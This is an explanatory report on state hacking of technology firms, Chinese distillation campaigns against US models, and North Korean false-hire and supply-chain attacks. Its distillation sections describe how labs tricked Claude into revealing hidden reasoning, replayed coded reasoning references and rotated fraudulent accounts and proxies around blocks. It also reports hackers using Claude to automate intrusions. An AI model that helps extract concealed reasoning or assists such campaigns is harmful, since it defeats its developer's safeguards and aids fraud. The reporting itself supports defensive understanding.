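The best-known statistics on state hacking of technology companies come from the American security firm CrowdStrike, whose *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 per cent of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the sector to groups linked to China, and 47 per cent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard operations" to a single North Korean group, Famous Chollima. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot be shares of the same total.

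The figures differ because CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the first calculation. The group places false hires in remote jobs, and CrowdStrike judged that its many operations would distort the comparison between countries, according to TechInformed. The 58 per cent is therefore China's share of the total without the most active state group.

The terms also differ. In a hands-on-keyboard intrusion, which CrowdStrike also calls an interactive intrusion, a person works directly inside the victim's systems instead of leaving malware to run. Famous Chollima's figure can include intrusions by people the victim had hired and given a login. Targeted intrusions appear to be a separate measure, since in CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) interactive intrusions against governments rose by 71 per cent in a year while targeted intrusions rose by 185 per cent. But in publicity for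 a podcast about the 2026 report, CrowdStrike described the 58 per cent as a share of interactive intrusions.

If both figures count the same kind of event, China's share of the total, including Famous Chollima, is about 31 per cent. Groups other than Famous Chollima account for 53 per cent of the total, and China accounts for 58.5 per cent of that.

| Country | CrowdStrike's share, without Famous Chollima | Estimated share with Famous Chollima |
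|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | about 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | about 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | about 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | about 3% |

On this estimate, North Korea, not China, was behind most state intrusions into technology companies. CrowdStrike had a good reason to count the North Korean group Famous Chollima separately, since it found that the group mainly wants money while the Chinese groups mainly want information. But quoting the 58 per cent figure without mentioning that it excludes Famous Chollima gives a misleading picture of state hacking as a whole.

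CrowdStrike's percentages for the four countries may also be based on few cases. They would fit a total of only 41 intrusions (24 Chinese, nine North Korean, six Iranian and two Russian), though the real total could be a multiple of that. If it was 41, two or three more Iranian cases would have changed the percentages noticeably. The percentages also cover only the intrusions that CrowdStrike detected and could attribute. Criminals carried out 65 per cent of all hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector.

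Even a perfect count would reveal little about AI theft, because CrowdStrike's definition of the sector includes computer hardware, semiconductors, software, IT services and consulting. An attack on an email provider counts as much as one on an AI laboratory. CrowdStrike's published examples include no case of a Chinese group taking AI material. Sunrise Panda targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. Murky Panda tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations across many industries, and Warp Panda kept long-term access to North American technology companies.

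CrowdStrike inferred the interest in AI from China's policies. Its summary describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" because China wants technological self-sufficiency. That inference is reasonable, but CrowdStrike also gives a competing explanation. Technology suppliers have access to their customers' networks, so a spy may break into a supplier only to reach a government office or a bank. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, was much less cautious in its press release, which said that Chinese groups were escalating espionage to steal AI capabilities they could not build fast enough themselves. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations and said that China opposes hacking.

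### Spying with AI is a different matter

Reports about Chinese hackers and AI are often about hackers using AI rather than stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model in about 30 attacks on companies and governments that September. AI automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*. The hackers misused Anthropic's service, but the disclosure did not involve theft of Claude's weights or Anthropic's research. The attacks do show that Chinese groups may soon be able to attack many more targets at once, including AI companies.

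The hackers who sent the 2024 phishing emails also used ChatGPT to look for software flaws and fix their code, through accounts that OpenAI found on their infrastructure while investigating the emails. In another case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that were used to help with phishing and showed "hallmarks" of work for Chinese intelligence. Those hackers' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. OpenAI's findings are evidence that the hackers were interested in that industry, but not that they stole chip designs.

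*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google also suspects UNC6508 of installing an AI model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The hackers didn't need to steal the model, which was open-weight, but they took their victims' computing power to run it. Running it there also hid their requests from commercial AI companies.

### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

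The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, identified no confirmed public theft of model weights as of December 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recorded no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the established state hacking groups it tracks.

The finding still appears to hold for states and frontier models in December 2026, but it is less certain if extended to all models and all thieves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Google's September report, extortion gangs stole "models", source code and prompts in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them. Their victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media organisations in North America and Europe. A stolen model normally includes its weights, so the gangs may well have stolen some. But Google did not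 name the victims, and a drug company's in-house model is far less valuable than the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The lack of a confirmed theft by a state offers little reassurance, because victims often don't know that they have lost anything. UNC6508 went unnoticed at one institution for over two years, and Google, which has some of the best security staff in the world, took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's uploads. A careful intelligence service also has good reason to keep a stolen model secret, since using it openly would alert the owner.

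Victims that know about a theft may not disclose it. OpenAI told its employees about the forum breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, after two people spoke anonymously to the New York Times. Executives did not announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. American laws on reporting data breaches mostly protect personal information, so a company that loses only its own research may have no duty to tell the public. Even when a theft becomes public, the culprit may remain unidentified, as in this case.

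The absence of public reports is still some evidence that frontier model weights have not been stolen. Weights are difficult to move unnoticed, and many employees, investigators and officials would probably hear about a confirmed theft. American politicians who want tighter restrictions on China would have a strong motive to publicise it. A long series of successful thefts would therefore be hard to hide, but one or two could easily have escaped notice. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence about training methods, because stealing them requires no large transfer.

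Distillation may also be a simpler explanation for the absence of attacks on frontier models. Google's threat analysts pointed out that it often makes a break-in unnecessary. In 2025, they saw no direct attacks by established state groups but repeatedly caught private companies and researchers attempting distillation.

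## Is training on a rival model's answers theft, and is Beijing behind it?

American companies and agencies accuse at least eight Chinese AI developers of distilling American models by training on their answers, in most cases through fake accounts or disguised connections. There is good evidence that large campaigns took place. Whether they count as theft under US law is unsettled, and no public evidence shows that Beijing ordered them.

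### How one model learns from another's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the training text become more probable.

A company that wants to distil a rival's model, called the teacher, first collects prompts that exercise the skills it is after, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher through the API and stores the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers as likely as possible, which means minimising this loss:

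$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

$x_i$ is one of $N$ prompts, $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ in the teacher's answer to it, $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token, and $T_i$ is the answer's length. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the token. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

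The formula does not include the teacher's weights. For a given prompt, the average loss over many sampled answers equals the randomness in the teacher's answers, which training the student does not change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so lowering the loss makes the student behave more like the teacher on that kind of prompt. Stored text is enough for this, but a developer distilling its own model can speed it up by using the teacher's full list of probabilities at each step.

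Text that includes the teacher's reasoning is more useful for training because it shows the student the steps as well as the result. American developers usually hide or summarise this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different trick. Most of the tricks failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

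Another trick exploited the coded reference that Claude's API returns in place of the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's servers use the reference to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text.

A teacher can help in ways the loss above does not capture. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the US think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data or to grade a weaker model's attempts at hard problems. The grades then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student learns from the teacher's assessments without imitating its text.

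### What the answers cost

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of conducting 13 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one prompt and its answer. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens and MiniMax paid $15 per million tokens, it would have paid $390,000 for 26 billion tokens.

The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange is probably too low. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. At that length, MiniMax's bill would be between $1.8 million and $4.9 million. The true bill could be much lower, since providers charge less for prompt tokens than for answer tokens, and some distillers share bulk subscriptions or use accounts opened with stolen cards. Even $4.9 million is far less than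 the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, though a distiller must also pay to train its own model.

DeepSeek, one of the three companies Anthropic accused in February, accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. By Lambert's method, its share was between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates for supervised fine-tuning, one stage of training DeepSeek's R1. This conflicts with CNAS's argument that even if the tokens were divided among the three companies, each share would exceed Epoch AI's estimate "by orders of magnitude."

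### The accusations, from one company to eight

OpenAI complained first, in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose reported low cost had startled investors. In April 2025 the House select committee on China, relying partly on information from OpenAI, concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek had kept copying from ChatGPT over the previous year, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

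Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed numbers, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Mahmood testified before the House select committee that all major US AI companies, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distillation. That overstated Google's position. CNAS notes that Google had described such campaigns, including one with over 100,000 prompts aimed at hidden reasoning, but had not explicitly named who ran them.

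The White House joined in on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* called these entities "China-backed", a stronger claim than saying they are based in China. By July the Trump administration was accusing Moonshot specifically of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

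Anthropic's second set of figures, published in September 2026, is far larger than the first. Every count in the table is a minimum, and the rows cover periods too different to rank them by intensity.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Named by the US agencies in September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Not accused | 151 million, May to July 2026 | Yes |
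| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July 2026 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 | Yes |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM) | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 | Yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | Yes |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 | No |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given | No |
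| StepFun | Not accused | Not accused | Yes |

In the time between the two reports, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges for the six weeks to 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another US think tank, rightly describes that count as a provider's allegation that nobody has independently verified. The period it covers also overlaps with that of the 151 million figure, so the two should not be added.

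The exchange counts measure how heavily these companies used Claude without permission, and only part of that use was distillation. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from Kimi or DeepSeek. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude for ordinary development work.

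The attribution to particular companies looks solid. In February Anthropic said that it had matched network addresses, request metadata and payment methods, traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and linked Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch.

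However, Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome. It campaigns for restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and it argued in the February announcement that distillation makes those restrictions more necessary.

### What the advisory gets wrong

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies sent their requests through the American developers' own APIs, through cloud providers, through services that offer many models over one connection, and through the transfer stations that resell access to customers in China. When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

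The agencies named the individual models they accused each company of copying, which makes the advisory unusually easy to check. Its section on DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at most three of the twelve were on sale by then.

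DeepSeek later released updated versions under similar names, and these could explain most of the list. For each American model, the table shows the first DeepSeek update released at least a month later, which is roughly the minimum time needed to collect the model's answers and train on them.

| American models on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version at least a month later |
|---|---|---|
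| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The dates are wrong even on this generous reading, because three of the models came out after mid-2025. The list also includes a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI has not used. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini for the first and GPT-4.1 nano for the second.

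These look like mistakes in compiling the list. They do not mean that DeepSeek was innocent, but they weaken the agencies' argument about the original models. The agencies called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the price of distilled data. That figure comes from the December 2024 technical report on V3, in which DeepSeek said that the sum excluded earlier research on data. Nine of the twelve listed models did not yet exist at that time, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o could still have contributed.

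Moonshot's list has a different flaw. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers needed no deception. The agencies' most striking charge against the company is that it used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm this. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes in any detail was by Z.ai, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

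The advisory's broadest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that the companies found the answers valuable, but not how good their models would have been without them. In *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published by Just Security in spring 2026, an analyst who favours sanctions conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. The advisory added names and routes, but no measurement of how much distillation contributed. Anthropic's representative Klein told Fox News in February that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them.

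Anthropic's reports cover five of the six companies and so support the advisory's main accusation. But the reports may not be independent of the advisory, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The charge against StepFun, the sixth company, has no such public support.

### Awareness in Beijing

The agencies were careful about the government's role, claiming only its likely "awareness" in the summary and its likely "knowledge" in the section on attribution. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported this as a practice that Beijing "tacitly encouraged but not directed". Encouragement goes further than awareness, and neither passage supports it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were detailed about methods but cautious about the state.

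The agencies published no evidence for even the limited claim, such as a meeting or an intercepted message. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI had complained publicly since early 2025 and the White House since April 2026, and the State Department had reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about it that month. By September, Chinese officials certainly knew of the accusations. It is harder to establish what they knew in late 2024, when the campaigns allegedly began.

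CNAS suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because three companies that wanted different capabilities used similar methods. Shared suppliers would explain this equally well, since companies that buy access from the same resellers will appear to behave alike whether or not anyone is directing them. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts carrying Alibaba's requests had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The companies also had an obvious commercial motive, because they compete fiercely with one another and the answers were cheap.

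Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that Chinese security agencies did not know the companies were forwarding customers' data to Claude. The requests that Moonshot relayed included surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. The customer, who thought he was using Kimi, was probably affiliated with China's armed forces. DeepSeek relayed work on a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. A government directing these operations would hardly have wanted such files to go to an American company. Beijing might still have known that the companies were training on American models.

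Beijing's two main replies differ. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, while the commerce ministry defended distillation itself. The commerce ministry's spokesperson called it "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models" and said American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

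Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not dispute any allegation about a particular company or the account of how requests travelled. The six companies did not answer requests for comment on the advisory, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News in February. DeepSeek had given a partial answer a year before the advisory, when *Nature* published the paper on R1 in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had absorbed AI-written text from the web. That answer covers the original R1 and OpenAI, but not the later accusations about Claude.

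The public evidence suggests that Beijing tolerates companies training on rival models' answers. The commerce ministry's promise to retaliate on the companies' behalf makes this more likely, since a government that disapproved could have said so. Evidence that Beijing directs the practice would have to come from inside the companies or the government, and the agencies have shown none.

### Is it theft?

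Kratsios separates "legitimate" distillation, which he says plays a vital role in open AI development, from covert, large-scale distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". For SCSP, the difference is whether the distillation is authorised. Developers distil their own models all the time, OpenAI sells tools that let customers do it, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop an open model. CNAS counts distillation as "adversarial" only if it serves a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction, so an American start-up that opened the same fake accounts would fall outside the definition.

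Breach of contract is the easiest wrong to establish. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and users must accept its terms. But breaking a contract is not theft, and the customer who accepted the terms may be an invented person or a reseller in Singapore. A breach of terms does not easily amount to a computer crime either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access on a computer.

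Much of the conduct fits fraud better than theft. Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and API keys taken from legitimate customers. The victims of a stolen card or key have lost something, whether or not copying a model's answers is legally theft. Deciding who is guilty is harder. If a reseller stole the keys and a laboratory only bought access, prosecutors would have to show that the laboratory knew they were stolen. The charge would then concern how the laboratory gained access to Claude, and would be equally serious whatever the laboratory used it for.

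The answers themselves can be called stolen only if they are trade secrets. Claude's answers are hard to call secret when Anthropic sells them to anyone in a permitted country, and federal trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering as improper. The hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for a trade secret because Anthropic actively conceals it, and extracting it by trickery looks more like theft than using purchased answers does.

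A federal appeals court's 2020 decision in *Compulife Software v. Newman* could help the American companies even with ordinary answers. The case concerned a firm that used a robot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's website. Each quote was public, but the court held that taking so many could still amount to improperly acquiring the secret database behind them. Prosecutors could argue that a model's weights resemble the database and its answers the quotes. The comparison is imperfect, because the robot copied stored records, while a model trained on another's answers only approximates that model's behaviour and does not contain its weights. No court is known to have ruled on whether the argument applies to distillation.

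Copyright gives the companies less protection, because American law covers only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed that rule for AI-generated art in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Most of what a distiller collects has no human author beyond the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it, which leaves the companies with little basis for a copyright suit.

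CyberScoop notes that the companies making this complaint face lawsuits themselves from authors, artists and media organisations for training on copyrighted work without permission. In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. It is hard to see why training on a chatbot's answers should be theft if training on other people's text is fair, as the companies argue in court.

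A reasonable answer is that a distiller uses deception to get text its owner refused to sell to it, and does so to build a direct competitor. By that argument, the fake accounts and stolen keys are wrong, and so are the pirated books. But neither that argument nor Beijing's point about American companies that distil Chinese models does much to show that training on the answers is wrong in itself. Where the Chinese models are open-weight and the licence allows distillation, their owners have already given permission.

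"Theft" is therefore accurate for the stolen keys and cards and arguable for the hidden reasoning. For ordinary answers, the word expresses a sense of injustice better than it describes current US law. A bill in Congress on the subject uses the phrase "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities", which avoids the question of whether the practice is theft. The bill would authorise sanctions but not require them.

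### Defences that also catch honest customers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies first improve their detection of distillation. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance and subscriptions with far more use than one person could manage. A single prompt is weak evidence of distillation, since a distiller's request for expert data analysis looks the same as an ordinary customer's. The pattern becomes visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of a prompt.

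A young company that has just launched a popular product can produce the same warning signs. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 5,000 of them run by distillers, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 honest customers, so about two out of three flagged accounts would be innocent, even though the detector is right about 99 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever distillers are a small minority.

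Anthropic can ask the user of a flagged account to prove his identity, and it bans those who fail. This is a nuisance for an honest customer, but he knows what has happened and can do something about it. The agencies' second recommendation is harder to defend. They want companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the stolen data are worth less. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Those answers could do serious harm if he is using them to check a contract or medical software.

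Altered answers could also reach people whom the provider never flagged. Proxy networks mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Claude's answers to users who did not know they were using Claude. A deliberately degraded answer might therefore reach a programmer in Europe who was paying for Kimi.

Other measures do less harm but affect everyone. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training but also tells honest users less about how the model reached an answer. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, because attackers used such edits to expose the reasoning, though developers sometimes have good reasons to make them. According to a summary by OffSeq, the agencies also advise differential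 privacy, which adds calibrated noise to a model's output to stop outsiders reconstructing individual items of training data. A distiller wants the model's general behaviour, so noise strong enough to ruin the distiller's data would probably also make the product worse for paying customers.

The third recommendation is that model developers, cloud providers and resellers should share what they see, because each sees only part of the activity of a distiller who spreads requests among them. Privacy promises are one obstacle. Amazon's cloud service, for example, guarantees that it will not share customers' prompts and answers with the companies whose models it hosts, and many businesses chose it partly for that reason. Just Security reports that uncertainty about what competition law allows rivals to tell each other has also limited exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.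 Sharing the technical fingerprints of fraudulent accounts would intrude far less on customers than sharing their conversations, and would probably survive an antitrust challenge.

Distillers can get around all these defences by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged the conversations they handled. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company to collect such records itself. The requests often came from genuine users with ordinary needs, so there was little for Anthropic to detect.

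## What has North Korea taken through hacking and false hires?

Governments have much better evidence that the North Korean state runs its hackers and false hires than that the Chinese state is behind distillation, but they have shown far less evidence of AI theft by North Korea. In the public case closest to AI theft, someone working through a North Korean job scheme took export-controlled files from a defence contractor that builds AI-powered equipment. Almost everything else on record concerns salaries and cryptocurrency.

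### How the remote-worker scheme runs

A North Korean programmer applies for remote jobs abroad under a stolen or invented name. He may live in North Korea, China, Russia, Southeast Asia or Africa, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which 11 governments issued together. Someone else may do the interview for him. Once he is hired, the employer sends a laptop to the home of a paid helper, believing that the worker lives there. The helper attaches a device that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees an American connection. Some helpers keep dozens of these laptops in what investigators call a laptop farm.

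The employer often pays the salary into the bank account of a helper, who keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad. The 11 governments say workers take the contracts to pass their earnings to their "parent North Korean agencies". The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue, according to *Black Hat Dispatch* (2026) by Nametag, a company that sells identity checks to employers.

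Some workers also copy their employer's code. According to Security Magazine, the FBI warned in January 2025 that they had held stolen code to ransom and sometimes published it.

The scheme raised nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. US agencies estimate that one worker earns at most $300,000 a year. Even if every worker earned that much, raising $800 million would take about 2,700 of them, so the real number is probably much higher. CrowdStrike found that the number of companies that had hired such workers more than tripled in a year, according to Fortune (2025).

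The workers apply for jobs almost everywhere. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes one group of 22 who sent more than 170,000 applications between December 2024 and September 2025, roughly 25 per worker per day, and received 76 offers, or roughly one for every 2,200 applications. Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that in August 2026 the FBI was investigating how a US federal agency had hired a North Korean.

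### The files from the AI defence contractor

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a ring that had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The ring operated from about 2021 to October 2024 and earned more than $5 million. Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed the American side and supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes.

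One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, an "overseas co-conspirator" remotely accessed the company's laptop and computer files without authorisation. The stolen data included information marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology.

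The department did not name the contractor or say how many files the intruder took or whether any of them concerned AI. "AI-powered" describes the company's products, but technical data on such a product could equally be about a motor or a radio. The alleged theft was therefore from a company that works on AI, but it may not have included AI research.

The connection to North Korea is stronger, although the Justice Department did not identify the person who opened the files, and the eight foreign defendants in the indictment are Chinese or Taiwanese. According to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in China in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. CIO Dive reported that one of the American helpers was a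 serving member of the US military with a Secret clearance. The clearance is alarming, but it isn't evidence that the helper passed on any secrets.

Kejia Wang pleaded guilty in September 2025 to conspiracies to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. Another helper, Zhenxing Wang, pleaded guilty to the fraud and laundering conspiracies in January 2026. In April the department announced prison sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang. Neither man pleaded guilty to economic espionage, trade-secret theft or illegally exporting military data. The pleas establish the employment fraud, but the account of the stolen files comes from court documents and has not been tested at trial. The eight foreign defendants remain at large.

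The motive for taking the files is unclear. The ring earned less than $50,000 per company on average, so salaries were probably the main purpose, but a worker who only wanted his salary had no need to copy military data. He may have planned to sell the files or demand a ransom, though the department has mentioned no ransom demand. He may also have taken them for North Korea's weapons makers, which makes this case the best public evidence that a false hire sought a company's technology for the state, though the technology may have been military equipment rather than AI.

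A second case, announced the same day, has a much clearer motive. Prosecutors accused a North Korean, Kim Kwang Jin, of using a stolen identity to join a blockchain research company in Atlanta in December 2020. Fifteen months later, he allegedly altered the source code of two programs that controlled the company's digital currency and sent himself about $740,000. The indictment does not accuse him of stealing the company's research.

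### Inside the hackers' own servers

North Korean hackers also pose as employers. They offer software developers well-paid jobs and ask them to complete a coding test that secretly installs malware on their computers. Security researchers call this scheme Contagious Interview. GitLab, a company that hosts code, found that the scheme had affected thousands of developers since at least 2022.

The most detailed look at such an operation comes from Vangelis Stykas, a Greek security researcher. In August 2026 he told the Black Hat conference that he had spent 22 months inside the hackers' servers. The hackers had infected their own computers with password-stealing malware, which gave him a way in. He could read their chat messages and source code, along with about five terabytes of data from their victims.

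The best-known result of his research is that the hackers compromised 1,640 companies in 57 countries, but the published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 96,000 | Developers' computers that ran a malicious software package |
| 1,640 | Companies that Stykas identified as affected from data on the hackers' servers |
| 700 to 800 | Companies where he judged that the hackers had gained severe access |
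| More than 175 | Organisations where he confirmed that stolen passwords or keys still worked |

The anonymous security commentator cyberwarrior76 argues in *INSIDE THE MACHINE* that 175 is the only defensible number of victims because Stykas has not published his definition of an affected company. 175 is the safest minimum, but the real number is almost certainly higher, since many stolen passwords would have stopped working by the time Stykas tried them.

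Stykas found that the hackers had full control of servers at a children's hospital that held millions of people's health records, and at a company that held criminal records. According to cyberwarrior76, they took cryptocurrency and ignored the records. A spy agency would normally value such records, so this is strong evidence that the hackers wanted money. But outsiders cannot check this finding, because Stykas has not released the data or explained exactly how he got access.

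The victims he named include the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Boston Children's Hospital and the Chinese phone manufacturer Oppo, according to Privacy Guides' *North Korean Hackers Breached Over 1,600 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). None is a leading AI developer. But he named only organisations that he thought had responded well, so the hundreds he did not name could include AI companies.

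The hackers' indifference to research may not last. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel warned that the hackers keep their access to companies after looking for cryptocurrency, and that a North Korean espionage team could take over that access. An AI company with no cryptocurrency might therefore lose nothing at first but remain exposed to later theft.

A North Korean group called WaterPlum also appears to be motivated by money. Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* that by September 2026 the group had compromised 30,000 devices and taken money or login details from 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. The $10.7m stolen averages about $1,500 per wallet, which suggests that the hackers take whatever they find instead of choosing a few valuable targets.

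### The attack on Mastra

On 17 June 2026, North Korean hackers inserted malware into Mastra, a free software framework for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Developers download Mastra from npm, a public library of code. The hackers had taken over the npm account of someone with permission to publish new versions.

The hackers prepared the attack the day before by uploading a harmless copy of a popular date-handling program under a similar name. Early on 17 June they added malware to the copy in a new version. Nineteen minutes later they began publishing Mastra packages that automatically installed it. They published 141 packages within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Any developer who installed or updated one of these packages ran the malware, even if their own program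 never used the package.

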